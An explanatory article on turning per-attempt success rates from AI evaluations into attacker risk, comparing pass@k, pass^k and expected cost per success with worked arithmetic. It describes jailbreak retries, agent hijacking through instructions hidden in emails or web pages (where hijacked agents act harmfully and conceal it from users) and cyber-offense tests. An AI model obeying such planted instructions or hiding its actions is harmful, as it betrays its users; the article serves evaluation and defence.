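# Converting per-attempt success rates into risk when an attacker can try repeatedly

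## Tries, trials and the three success measures

In an AI evaluation, someone sets a model a task, usually several times, and records how often it succeeds. Companies, government institutes and university groups run these tests partly to judge risk, such as whether a model can help someone break into a computer network, or whether its safeguards hold when someone tries to get round them. The result is often a success rate per attempt. But an attacker can ask again, reword the request, leave the attempts running overnight and keep only the output that worked. The per-attempt rate therefore has to be converted into the attacker's chance of success, and the conversion depends on what the attacker needs and how many attempts they get.

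Suppose a single attempt succeeds 2% of the time on a given model and task. If an attacker gets 50 independent tries, each with the same 2% chance, the chance that all of them fail is 0.98^50, or 36.4%, so the chance of at least one success is 63.6%. If the attacker instead gets three such tries and needs all of them to succeed, the chance is 0.02^3, which is 0.0008%, or one in 125,000. The 2%, 63.6% and 0.0008% figures are all correct for the same model and task.

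### The evaluator's trials and the attacker's tries

An evaluator runs the task n times to estimate the success rate, and each run is a trial. An attacker gets k attempts at the real target, each of which is a try. The evaluator's budget sets n, which determines how precisely they can estimate the 2% success rate. The value of k comes from the threat model, a stated account of who attacks, with what resources, against what target and with how many tries. An evaluator who counts 20 successes in 1,000 trials can't infer from that result whether the attacker will get five tries or 5,000.

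The literature often blurs tries and trials. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines any attempt at a task as a trial, then explains one of its measures in terms of k attempts and the other in terms of k trials. NIST, the US standards institute, uses "trials per item" to mean the evaluator's repeats. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) are more careful in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*. The usual calculation draws groups of k from runs the evaluator already has, and they distinguish these groups from the k future attempts whose chance of success the calculation estimates.

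### Definitions, and what independence means

Write p for the per-attempt success rate, the probability that a single attempt at a task succeeds. The other two measures bring in the number of tries:

- pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k, the probability that at least one of k tries succeeds
- pass^k = p^k, the probability that all k tries succeed

The three measures are equal when there is only one try. With more tries they diverge, at a rate that depends heavily on p. The table compares the 2% task with one that has a 75% success rate, the figure Anthropic uses as its example.

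| Tries (k) | pass@k, p = 2% | pass^k, p = 2% | pass@k, p = 75% | pass^k, p = 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 75% | 75% |
| 3 | 5.9% | 0.0008% | 98.4% | 42.2% |
| 10 | 18.3% | effectively 0 | 99.9999% | 5.6% |
| 50 | 63.6% | effectively 0 | effectively 100% | 0.00006% |

Anthropic writes that by k = 10, pass@k is close to 100% and pass^k is close to zero. That is roughly right when each try has a 75% chance of success. At 2% per try, an attacker with ten tries still has about a four in five chance of failing every time, and needs 35 tries for a better than even chance of at least one success.

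The attacker's pass@k is one minus the safeguard's pass^k. A safeguard that blocks 98% of attempts has a 36.4% chance of blocking 50 in a row, which is its pass^50. The attacker's pass@50 is the remaining 63.6%. Anyone comparing two published figures therefore needs to check whether the judge (the person, program or model that labels each output a success or a failure) was counting the attacker's successes or the safeguard's.

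Both formulas require the tries to be alike, meaning that p is the same each time, and independent, meaning that the outcome of one try does not change the chances of the next. Milletarì and Kundu state the condition as independence between runs given the task's own success probability. That qualification matters because ten failures in a row may well lower an observer's estimate of p, even though under independence they do not lower p itself. The condition also applies to each task separately, so when tasks differ in difficulty, using their average success rate in the formulas generally gives the wrong answer.

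Evaluators make trials nearly independent by resetting everything between them. Real targets aren't reset between tries, but the model's output still varies randomly. This can happen even at temperature 0, the setting at which a model should always choose its most likely next word. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of AI agents (models that work through a task in many steps, using tools) on 500 software-repair tasks. At temperature 0, one model in one setup scored from 19.8% to 25.2% across ten supposedly identical passes through the tasks. An attacker who resends the same request word for word may therefore get a different result.

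The same experiment shows that p depends on the whole configuration, not just the model. The model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0, with the same surrounding software. If an attacker controls such settings and chooses the better one, a p measured under the worse one will be too low.

### Where the measures came from

Neither pass@k nor pass^k began in security. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) popularised pass@k when it introduced OpenAI's Codex, a model that wrote short Python functions from a description. The paper took the measure from Kulal and colleagues (2019), who counted a problem as solved if any of k generated programs passed its tests. Chen and colleagues generated 200 programs (n) for each of 164 hand-written problems and estimated pass@k for values of k up to 100, so n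 and k were separate numbers from early on. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample each and 70.2% with 100.

The paper considers repeated sampling because real programming involves trying several approaches and fixing bugs, and drawing many samples and keeping one that works approximates this. It also describes a patient attacker fairly well. On one of the paper's example problems, a single sample succeeded with probability 0.005, so the formula gives a 39% chance of at least one working program in 100 tries.

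*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) addresses the opposite concern, that an agent which handles a request correctly on some attempts will still fail some customers. The benchmark tests customer-service agents. One language model plays a customer who wants to return a kettle or change a flight, the agent under test talks to the customer and edits a database, and a program checks the final database against the only correct outcome. The paper proposes pass^k for work that needs reliability and describes pass@k as suited to discovering solutions. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, completed about 61% of the retail tasks on a single trial, but its pass^8, the chance of succeeding in all eight trials of a task, was about 25%.

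Evaluators can compute all three measures from one set of runs. Bjarnason and colleagues report that DeepSWE-preview, in the setup where it did best, scored 34.4% per attempt, 52.9% on pass@5 and 15.5% on pass^5. They treat pass@k as the optimistic bound on performance and pass^k as the pessimistic one, which makes sense when the reader wants the model to succeed. For a reader defending against an attack, pass@k is the pessimistic bound and pass^k the optimistic one.

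### One result on either side of a limit

A threshold decision, such as whether to release a model or add safeguards, depends on whether a measured value crosses a set limit. Suppose the limit R, the highest acceptable probability of attacker success, is 10%. The 2% task is well under R on its per-attempt rate, even further under on pass^3, and far over on pass@50. The result under pass@k also depends on k. Pass@5 is 9.6% and pass@6 is 11.4%, so adding one try to the threat model puts the task over the limit even though the model and test data haven't changed.

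This is why "attack success rate", the share of attacks that succeed, means little without the number of tries allowed per attack. The rate here is 2% if an attack is one request, but 63.6% if it is a campaign of 50 requests.

Measured results diverge in the same way. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 models 199 office and consultation tasks, with three trials per task, each in a fresh isolated environment. The tasks are benign, but the same arithmetic applies to attacks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied on pass@3 at 82.9%, but scored 67.8% and 57.8% on pass^3, a gap of 20 tasks. A 60% limit on pass^3 would therefore separate two models that no limit on pass@3 could. Claude Opus 4.6 scored slightly below Sonnet on pass@3 and above it on pass^3, though the pass@3 difference is a single task, too small to rely on.

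Ye and colleagues also made the agents' tools fail or stall at random on up to 60% of calls. Pass@3 stayed nearly flat, while pass^3 fell by as much as 24 percentage points. They did not test this with attacks. If attacks behave similarly, a safeguard that only makes each attempt less reliable would look effective on pass^3 but do little against an attacker who needs only one success.

Official guidance does not yet settle which measure to use. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to decide a test's purpose before they develop or run it, because the purpose shapes how they score and report the results. The network has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. Its document does not cover adversarial testing of safeguards or the interpretation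 of results. NIST has noticed a related ambiguity: evaluators often publish a single accuracy score that could describe either performance on a fixed set of questions or expected performance on the larger population of similar questions.

### What counts as one attempt

All of this assumes an agreed definition of a single attempt. Chen and colleagues counted each generated program as one attempt, which succeeded only if it passed all its tests. Yao and colleagues counted an entire conversation, from the customer's opening request to the final state of the database. Milletarì and Kundu generalise this to the trajectory, meaning everything the agent does in one run at a task, including its tool calls and any exchanges with a user. By that definition, an agent that writes code, sees it fail and fixes it within the same run has made one attempt.

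The unit must be the same for p and k. Suppose the 2% is a rate per conversation and a conversation runs to ten messages. An attacker limited to 50 conversations has a 63.6% chance of at least one success, but one limited to 50 messages can hold only five conversations and has a 9.6% chance. An evaluator who measures p per conversation but sets k to the message limit would therefore overstate the risk more than sixfold. Recomputing p per message doesn't easily solve this, because the model sees earlier messages when it answers later ones, so the messages within a conversation are not independent tries.

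A cruder mistake is to count the parts of an attempt as attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes software that used the number of unit tests (small automatic checks on a piece of code) in the standard pass@k formula instead of the number of independent runs. The paper compares two submissions, one that passes four of its ten tests and one that passes two of its five, so each passes 40%. With k = 5, the miscounted formula gives 0.976 for the ten-test submission and 1.000 for the five-test one, because selecting all five tests must include one that passed. Both submissions fail as whole programs, so each should be entered as one run with no successes.

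In a simulation with three artificial agents, the miscount produced scores between 0.96 and 0.98. When Jiang and colleagues counted whole runs instead, the scores fell to between 0 and 0.125. They present the error as current practice in the field, but they demonstrate it only in their own framework and on synthetic data, so it is unclear how common the error is.

Their small trial on real software faults is easier to interpret. An agent made one attempt at each of five tasks and solved one, a rate of 20%, while its submissions passed 80% of the hidden tests on average. In one failure, the agent's change passed all 644 tests that had worked before but failed both tests for the fault it was meant to repair. Anyone scoring attacks could similarly mistake partial credit for success. A run that completes four of an attack's ten steps and then stalls is one failed attempt, whatever partial credit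 the evaluator also records.

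## The case for counting any success within a fixed number of tries

An attacker who wants an AI agent to forward a confidential file needs it to do so only once. If the agent refuses 49 times and complies on the 50th, the file has still leaked. The case for basing a threshold decision on pass@k, the probability of at least one success in k tries, assumes that one success is enough to cause the harm and that failed tries set the attacker back very little. Where both hold, the attacker has no reason to care how often a single try fails, and a defender who looks only at that rate will underestimate the risk.

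Retrying a failed attack on a language model often takes little effort, because a short script can send the same request thousands of times. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* that tests with one attempt per request underestimate real risk. They consider the success rate over many attempts the more faithful measure.

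Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of plain repetition in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. They sent 50 harmful requests, without disguising or rewording them, to Llama 2-7B, a small model that Meta released in 2023. With one response per request, none of their three automated judges counted any successes. With 100 responses per request, a judge that scored how specific and convincing the answers were counted successes on 25 of the 50 requests. Some of the responses were incoherent or off topic, and every extra response gives a fallible judge another chance to mislabel a failure as a success, so the true figure may be well below 50%. But even if the true figure is much smaller, the single-response test missed it completely.

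The number of tries can also change which attack looks more dangerous. Feng and colleagues compared two attack methods against OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, and the one that succeeded less often on a single attempt was ahead by 15 attempts. This can happen when one method works almost every time on a few requests while the other has a small chance on most of them. Nguyen and colleagues found that a method that drew up to 25 responses per request led one that drew a single response by 32 percentage points, but trailed it by 50 points when each could draw at most five. They also simplified the first method's search for the second comparison, so the number of responses may not explain the whole change.

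### Two measurements of repeated attacks on agents

In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in something an agent will read, such as an email or a web page, and the agent follows them. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, released in January 2025 by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, describes an early experiment on repeated attacks of this kind. CAISI staff tested an agent running on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They used five hijacking tasks, one as mild as sending a harmless email to a stranger and others far more damaging, and ran each attack 25 times. The average success rate rose from 57% on a single attempt to 80% over repeated attempts.

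That model is long out of date, so neither figure describes a current system. The experiment is still useful as a check on the arithmetic. If every attempt had had an independent 57% chance, fewer than one attack in a billion would have failed 25 times running, and the average would have been practically 100%. It stopped at 80%, so the attempts can't all have had the same independent chance. Repetition helped a lot, though much less than the simple formula predicts from the average. CAISI also limited its conclusion to applications where attackers can repeat an attack, and named low cost as the reason retries help them. (Its staff wrote new attacks for the same model too, but improving an attack is a different matter from repeating one.)

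*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger measurement from a public red-teaming competition, in which 464 participants competed for a $40,000 prize pool by trying to hijack agents running on 13 models. In most scenarios, an attempt succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and its reply to the user gave no sign of it. Participants succeeded in 8,648 of 271,588 attempts (3.2%), and at least once against every model. Per-attempt success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since replaced both.

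The number of successes against each model rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, so participants kept succeeding after their first ideas. This supports the premise that more tries bring more successes. But participants read each response, revised their text and chose when to ask for a verdict, so a rate from the competition is an average over many people, scenarios and versions of an attack, not the success rate of one attack repeated 271,588 times. They also had advantages that real attackers often lack, such as seeing the agent's conversation and knowing exactly which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are in a single turn, and warn against reading them as real-world attack success rates.

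### Estimating pass@k from a set of trials

The simplest way to estimate pass@k is to run k trials of a task and see whether any succeeds. For a single task the answer can only be 0 or 100%, and Chen and colleagues point out that results obtained this way can vary a lot. They run more than k trials and use this estimator:

- estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

Here c is the number of successes among the n trials, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of possible groups of k trials that contain only failures, so subtracting it from one gives the share with at least one success.

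Suppose an evaluator runs ten trials, one succeeds, and the threat model allows the attacker five tries. There are 252 ways to choose five trials from ten, and 126 of them leave out the one that succeeded, so the estimate is 1 − 126/252, or 50%. (A quicker way to see this is that a random five of the ten trials have an even chance of including any particular one.)

The attacker's five tries will be five separate runs of the model, so drawing five different trials from the ten imitates them better than a draw that can count the same trial twice. The alternative, putting the observed 10% straight into 1 − (1 − p)^5, gives 41%. This amounts to drawing five trials with replacement, putting each one back before drawing the next, so the same failure can come up repeatedly and take the place of the success.

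An answer of 41% is exactly right for a task whose true success rate is 10%, but the evaluator doesn't know the true rate. Suppose it is 10% and the ten-trial test is repeated many times. About 35% of the tests will produce no successes, and both methods will then estimate zero. To be right on average, a method has to make up for those zeros by giving estimates above 41% when there are successes. The estimator of Chen and colleagues does this and averages 41% over all the tests, while the plug-in method, which uses the observed rate, averages only 35%.

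Chen and colleagues prove that their estimator is unbiased, meaning right on average, whatever the true rate. They found that the plug-in method still underestimated pass@k when n was more than five times k. In a risk assessment, a developer who uses the plug-in method and runs fewer trials will on average report a lower pass@k for the same model, which makes the model look safer.

An estimate that is right on average can still be wrong in a single unlucky test. Milletarì and Kundu note that when a test records zero successes, the estimate is zero for every k, even though the true rate may not be zero. The usual estimate of the standard error is also zero, which makes the result look certain. In the example, about a third of evaluators would report no risk on a task where an attacker with five tries has a 41% chance of succeeding at least once.

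### When the attacker has more tries than the evaluator has trials

The estimator only works if n is at least k, because it requires choosing k different trials from the n that were run. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove that testing more tasks generally doesn't make up for having too few trials per task. When evaluators pool the results of many tasks with n trials each, the success counts determine the average pass@k only for k up to n. For larger k, different mixes of easy and hard tasks can produce identical test results but differ in pass@k.

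Suppose every task on one benchmark has a 10% success rate, while on a second benchmark one task in ten always succeeds and the rest never do. With one trial per task, both show successes on 10% of trials, however many tasks the evaluator adds. But an attacker with 50 tries at a randomly chosen task has a 99.5% chance of success on the first benchmark and a 10% chance on the second. Running each task twice would begin to distinguish the benchmarks, because on the second benchmark both trials of a task would always have the same result.

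Evaluators can still bound pass@k without knowing the mix of tasks. Extra tries never hurt the attacker, so pass@k for a larger k is at least the measured pass@n. It is highest if every task has the same success rate. If the average pass@10 is 4%, Singh and Singh's formula gives an average pass@50 between 4% and 18.5%, before allowing for sampling error. A decision-maker whose risk limit R is 10% can't tell from this range whether the model exceeds that limit.

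The range can be far wider than that. Singh and Singh used public results for four combinations of model and problem set in mathematics and programming, with 10,000 runs of each problem, to work out what a test with 16 trials per problem could have established. The possible values for the chance of failing 1,000 times in a row differed by a factor of 1.5 in the best case and more than 2,600 in the worst.

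Assuming a distribution for success rates across requests narrows the range. Feng and colleagues assume a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. From 100 trials per request, they predicted the success rate over 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. This is good evidence for the attacks they tested but weaker evidence for a new attack, because the forecast depends on requests with very low success rates, and 100 trials provide the least information about those.

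### The objection that k is arbitrary

If evaluators can choose k freely, they can choose the answer. A task that succeeds once in a million attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success in a million tries, and any fixed rate above zero approaches 100% as k grows. A measure that gives nearly every system a score of 100% can't tell good safeguards from bad ones. The lowest and highest rates from the red-teaming competition show the effect, if every try is independent and has the model's average chance of success:

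| Tries (k) | pass@k, p = 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.5) | pass@k, p = 8.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| 10 | 4.9% | 58.9% |
| 100 | 39.4% | 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | effectively 100% |

One model is 17 times as vulnerable as the other on a single try, but they look equally unsafe at 1,000 tries. With R at 10%, Opus 4.5 passes at ten tries and fails at 100, so someone could choose k to get whichever verdict they wanted.

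The reply is that the threat model sets k, the number of attempts, so evaluators aren't free to choose it. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) provide a basis for this reply in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. They treat an attack success rate as an estimate of a quantity defined by the threat model, which specifies what counts as success and the attacker's goals, conditions and resources. Comparing a one-attempt rate with a best-of-many rate is therefore like comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another, and more data can't make the comparison fair.

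The threat model often limits k. If an assistant reads its owner's inbox once a day and an attacker can get one malicious email into each reading, the attacker has about 30 tries a month. At a 0.5% success rate per try, that gives a 14% chance of at least one success. Someone who has downloaded a model's weights can run the model on their own hardware for as long as they can pay for the electricity, and may have millions of tries. If so, a pass@k close to 100% is the correct result. A low success rate per attempt will not stop this attacker, so any protection has to come from somewhere else.

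Reporting the per-attempt rate doesn't avoid the choice of k either, because a decision-maker who compares that rate directly with R has set k to 1. This assumes that the attacker tries once and gives up, which is implausible for most attackers.

The objection is partly right, because a threat model may only give k to within a factor of ten, and in the table that is enough to move Opus 4.5 across the limit. But when p is small, pass@k depends almost entirely on the product of k and p. A tenfold error in k therefore distorts the result about as much as a tenfold error in p, and evaluators still use p even though they can only estimate it. Publishing results for several values of k helps, as long as evaluators choose the values before the test. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of weaknesses in safety evaluation, recommends this approach. The decision-maker still has to choose which k determines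 the threshold decision, and the analysis plan should derive it from an attacker's budget.

Across a set of tasks, the average pass@k approaches the share of tasks whose success rate is above zero. That share may be well under 100%, so the claim that everything approaches 100% is also too strong. In the programming data that Singh and Singh analysed, the model Llama-3-70B-Instruct failed all 10,000 runs on 87 of 140 problems, and its chance of failing 1,000 times in a row, averaged across problems, was about 71%. The competition's participants found successful attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 in only 13 of 37 scenarios. These results don't prove that the remaining success rates are exactly zero, but the difference between zero and a very small rate may not matter over any number of tries a real attacker is likely to have.

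### One attacker's tries and everyone's

Even with an agreed threat model, it can be unclear whether k is the number of tries by one attacker or by all attackers combined. Suppose 1,000 people each make three tries at a target, and each try has an independent 0.5% chance of success. Each person has about a 1.5% chance of succeeding at least once, but it is almost certain that at least one of the 3,000 tries will succeed. If R is 10%, the risk from any one attacker is well under the limit, while the combined risk is far over it. Whoever sets R therefore has to specify whether it applies to one attacker or to all of them together.

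The version a decision-maker needs depends on the harm. If a single success by anyone would be a disaster, such as leaking information that can't be made secret again, then k should include everyone's tries. If each success harms a different victim, as when hijacked assistants send phishing emails, the chance of at least one success soon gets too close to 100% to be informative. The expected number of successes, the total number of tries multiplied by p, is more useful. It is 15 in the example and would double if twice as many people attacked. Dziemian and colleagues warn that low rates still matter at this kind of scale, when agents process thousands of external inputs a day. Only the malicious inputs count as tries, however.

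CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that at least one attack succeeded against every model, and that the number of successful attacks differed sharply between models. The first finding is the competition's best-known result, but it took hundreds of people and more than 250,000 attempts, so it gives little idea of what one person could do. Participants made about 12,000 attempts against Opus 4.5, and most models drew between 130 and 160 attackers. If Opus 4.5 was typical, that is about 80 attempts per attacker. At a success rate of 0.5% per attempt, 80 independent tries would give a 33% chance of at least one success. This rough estimate doesn't describe any particular attacker, because a small number of skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results.

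Adding up everyone's tries is further complicated because attackers can copy each other. Dziemian and colleagues found a group of 63 nearly identical successful attacks, all from one participant, that together worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models. If an attack like that circulates, the next person to use it has much better odds than the average rate suggests, and a calculation with a constant p will understate the risk. Limiting requests per account caps what one attacker can do, provided they can't open more accounts, but it doesn't prevent copying or reduce the number of attackers.

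## The case for the per-attempt rate joined to cost

A published pass@k depends on the evaluator's choice of k, and a reader who expects a different number of tries often can't convert it to that number. For example, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 (a system card is a developer's report on a model's tests and safeguards) includes tests in which the model attacks simulated computer networks. The model passes a scenario if at least one of 16 trials succeeds, so it gets the same "pass" whether it succeeds once or all 16 times. Even a model with a 5% chance of success per trial would pass 56% of the time.

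The per-attempt rate p keeps this information and assumes nothing about k. It is also what the trials measure directly. Successes divided by trials is right on average for any number of trials, whereas Chen and colleagues' estimator needs at least k trials. Readers with different threat models can use the same published rate. A company whose assistant might read 30 malicious emails a month can set k to 30, and a developer deciding whether to release a model's weights can set it to a million.

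A high per-attempt rate can also matter in its own right. OpenAI reports pass@1, which is the same as p, on CVE-Bench, a test of whether a model can find and exploit real vulnerabilities in web applications. OpenAI says it measures consistency because consistency affects the cost of finding a vulnerability and because a consistent model may evade defences that look for large numbers of attempts.

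Readers can convert the rate properly only if the evaluator publishes it for each task. The UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.4 on expert-level cyber tasks. OpenAI's system card for the later GPT-5.5 reports GPT-5.4's average scores as 52.4% on pass@1 and 71.4% on pass@5, each with a margin of error of nearly 20 points. Putting 52.4% into the formula with five tries gives 97.6%, well above the measured pass@5 score even after allowing for the margin.

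UK AISI also found that models kept improving as it let them use more tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write, which developers charge for), up to its limit of 50 million per attempt. The per-attempt rate therefore depends on how much the evaluator was willing to spend on each attempt, so a rate published without a cost is incomplete even if the attacker never retries.

### Expected cost per success

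In December 2025 Irregular, a security company that tests models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, proposed publishing cost alongside the success rate. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* defines expected cost per success as the total cost of all runs divided by the number of successful runs. On a challenge involving misused cryptography, a leading model succeeded in 1.7% of runs at an average of $3.81 a run, or $224 per success. On a challenge that required moving through a network and exploiting a known vulnerability, the same model succeeded in 4.16% of runs at $40.18 a run, or $965 per success. The network challenge has the higher success rate, but each success costs more than four times as much.

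Irregular argues that people read a model's low score as they would a student's, where repeated failure suggests a lack of skill. A model may have the skill but show it only occasionally, and then the main remaining barrier is the cost of running it again. At $1 a run, a 1% success rate means an average of $100 per success, which many attackers can afford. Irregular concludes that evaluators should treat a challenge as practically solved if its success rate is low but its cost is manageable. That is reasonable for the $224 challenge. Whether $965 is manageable depends on what the attacker stands to gain, which the measure doesn't include.

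Most of the money goes on failed runs. Successful runs averaged $2.87 on the cryptography challenge and $7.15 on the network one, because the model stops when it reaches the goal, while a failed run can continue to the evaluator's limit. That limit was 100 steps on the cryptography challenge and 1,000 on the network one, which partly explains the difference in cost per run. The cost per success therefore depends on where the evaluator cuts runs off. If every success on the network challenge came before the run had cost $10, an attacker who abandoned each run at $10 would pay about $240 per success instead of $965. Irregular publishes only the average cost of a successful run, so the real saving could be smaller. It acknowledges that results under a fixed step limit reflect both the model's capability and an arbitrary boundary, and suggests basing the cutoff on what relevant attackers could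 spend.

A small number of successes also makes the expected cost very uncertain. Irregular doesn't state how many runs produced its rates. If the 1.7% came from one success in 60 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would be 0.04% to 8.9%, and the expected cost could be from about $43 to $9,000.

If no run succeeds, the expected cost per success can't be calculated. Irregular asks evaluators to report how much they spent before giving up, since a challenge that remains unsolved after $10,000 is very different from one abandoned after $2. If trials are independent and alike, zero successes in n trials rule out a success rate above about 3/n with 95% confidence, so the expected cost per success is at least about a third of the total spent. That is roughly $3,300 for the first challenge and 67 cents for the second.

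### Which attackers the measure describes

Irregular has in mind groups that lack a state's resources, target many systems, can retry with little fear of the consequences and are content to succeed occasionally. These groups can afford an operation that costs $100 or even $1,000. Defenders have to pick such attacks out from many failed attempts and ordinary traffic, and monitoring everything may cost them more than attacking costs the attacker. Skilled attackers with large budgets already exist, so Irregular is more concerned that AI might let people who previously lacked the ability run many complex attacks at once.

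The measure fits poorly when a skilled group, often backed by a state, attacks one specific live system. A failed attempt can alert the defenders or close off the route, so a high chance of success within a few attempts may matter more than the cost of each attempt.

Cost is also a poor guide when something other than money limits the number of tries. An attacker who can get only one malicious email a day into an assistant's inbox, with a 0.5% success rate per email, has a 14% chance of succeeding at least once in a month, but the expected cost per success is only the price of sending 200 emails. The attacker would look far more dangerous if an evaluator reported only that cost than if the evaluator also reported the limit on tries.

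Even where money is the barrier, the attacker's costs may differ from the evaluator's. Irregular points out that a sophisticated attacker who has already invested in tools may pay less per run, while an unskilled one who can't reproduce the evaluator's setup may pay more. Tests also often omit a live system's active defences, which would change both the likelihood and the cost of a success. Irregular recommends adding a buffer for attackers with better methods, but doesn't say how large it should be.

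### From average cost to the attacker's budget

An attacker whose expected cost is $224 may get lucky for $4 or still have nothing after $600. If the tries are independent and equally likely to succeed, the number of tries up to and including the first success follows a geometric distribution:

- P(first success on try j) = (1 − p)^(j−1) × p

The mean of this distribution is 1/p tries, or about 59 at a success rate of 1.7%. At $3.81 per try, that gives Irregular's figure of $224. The number of tries needed for a chance q of at least one success is ln(1 − q) / ln(1 − p), rounded up, which comes from setting pass@k equal to q and solving for k. The table uses the average cost of a run for every try.

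| Chance of at least one success | Cryptography challenge (1.7%, $3.81 a try) | Network challenge (4.16%, $40.18 a try) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 tries, $27 | 3 tries, $121 |
| 50% | 41 tries, $156 | 17 tries, $683 |
| 95% | 175 tries, $667 | 71 tries, $2,853 |

An attacker prepared to spend the average of $224 on the cryptography challenge has about a 64% chance of success. A 95% chance requires $667, three times the expected cost. A threshold decision usually depends on the low end of the distribution, where budgets are small. If R is 10%, an attacker with only $27 is already over the limit. Because $100 buys 26 tries and a 36% chance of success, a decision-maker who saw the $224 average and concluded that someone with $100 couldn't afford the attack would be badly wrong.

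When p is small, the chance of success with a budget B is approximately 1 − e^(−B/E), where E is the expected cost per success, so the risk depends only on the ratio of budget to expected cost. Keeping the risk under 10% requires an expected cost at least about 9.5 times the attacker's budget. Analysts still have to choose a budget in place of the number of attempts k, but a budget is often easier to justify because they may have a better idea of what a criminal group can spend than of how many times it will try.

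The average is a much better guide for an attacker who wants many successes. At $224 each, 100 successes cost $22,400 on average, with a standard deviation of only about $2,200, because lucky and unlucky stretches largely cancel out. This is another reason expected cost suits the attackers Irregular describes, who spread their efforts over many systems, better than an attacker who needs one particular success on a fixed budget.

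The geometric distribution is memoryless, so an attacker who has spent $224 without success still expects to spend another $224. Real attackers don't know p, however, so a long run of failures may reasonably persuade them that p is lower than they thought and that they should stop.

### Published costs and falling prices

System cards report cost unevenly. Irregular noted one early exception to the general silence: Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the average cost per trial and the average cost of a successful trial on one cyber evaluation. Dividing the average cost per trial by the success rate gives the expected cost per success. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 card reports Irregular's measure directly, for three groups of challenges:

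| Challenges | Average success rate | Average cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability research and exploitation | 83% | $10.80 |
| Network attack simulation | 100% | $3.70 |
| Evasion of detection | 73% | $12.90 |

These costs cover use of the model through OpenAI's paid interface, but not the attacker's own time and equipment. They also cover only the challenges the model solved. An unsolved challenge has no cost per success, and leaving it out keeps the average low. If a later model solves that challenge at great expense, the average may rise even though the later model is more capable.

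Later reports include less cost information. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 card includes Irregular's success rates but no costs. On cost, the GPT-5.5 card reports only that the average cost per success on CyScenarioBench, Irregular's set of long, multi-stage attack scenarios, fell by a factor of 2.7 from GPT-5.4. The success rate also rose from 9% to 26%, which by itself would cut the cost per success by a factor of about 2.9 if each run cost the same. But the GPT-5.4 card puts that model's rate at 11%, in which case the higher success rate would explain a factor of only 2.4, and cheaper runs would explain the rest. Without dollar figures, readers can't tell how much of the fall came from the higher success rate and how much from cheaper runs.

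Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded slightly more often than GPT-5.5 on the same scenarios, at 28%, while its cost per success across Irregular's challenges was similar or slightly higher. Judged by success rate, GPT-5.6 Sol is a little more dangerous, but an attacker with a fixed budget might do no better with it. In its card for the GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI estimates what some evaluations would cost at its regular prices, but a cost per evaluation must be combined with a success rate to show what an attacker would spend.

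A change in price can change the risk even if the success rate stays the same. Suppose the price of running the model on the cryptography challenge falls tenfold while p stays at 1.7%. The expected cost of a success drops from $224 to about $22. An attacker with $100 can afford 262 tries instead of 26, which raises their chance of success from 36% to 99%. A developer who approved the model before the price cut would have to reconsider, even though repeating the test would give the same success rate.

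Irregular suggests rerunning tests regularly or publishing token counts next to the dollar costs. Token counts are the simpler remedy, because anyone can multiply them by the current price. The GPT-5.2 figures, for example, assume GPT-5's prices, and a different price would change all three in proportion. A developer could also meet a limit stated only in dollars by charging more. The higher price would deter paying attackers, but not one who had stolen the model's weights.

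### Limits on the answer rate per query

Some developers have set limits on a per-attempt rate without specifying a cost or a number of tries. Under the December 2025 version of its Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, xAI (2025), the company behind the Grok models, would accept a model for deployment if the model answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries. xAI measured this on an internal set of biology and chemistry queries that it developed with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit. An earlier version from August 2025 had the same limit, which the critical blog post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* quotes.

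The 1 in 20 limit no longer applies. In the version that took effect on 30 June 2026, xAI (2026) sets no numerical limit and bases its decisions on risk tiers, safety margins and an overall judgment of the evidence. The old limit is still a useful example of what a per-query limit does not specify.

If every try had an independent 5% chance of getting an answer, an attacker would have a 14% chance of getting at least one after three tries, a better than even chance after 14 and a 99.4% chance after 100. Keeping the risk under 10% over 100 independent tries would require cutting the chance per try to about 1 in 950. Retrying would also cost little. At an illustrative price of one cent per query, an attacker facing the 5% rate would spend an average of 20 cents to get an answer.

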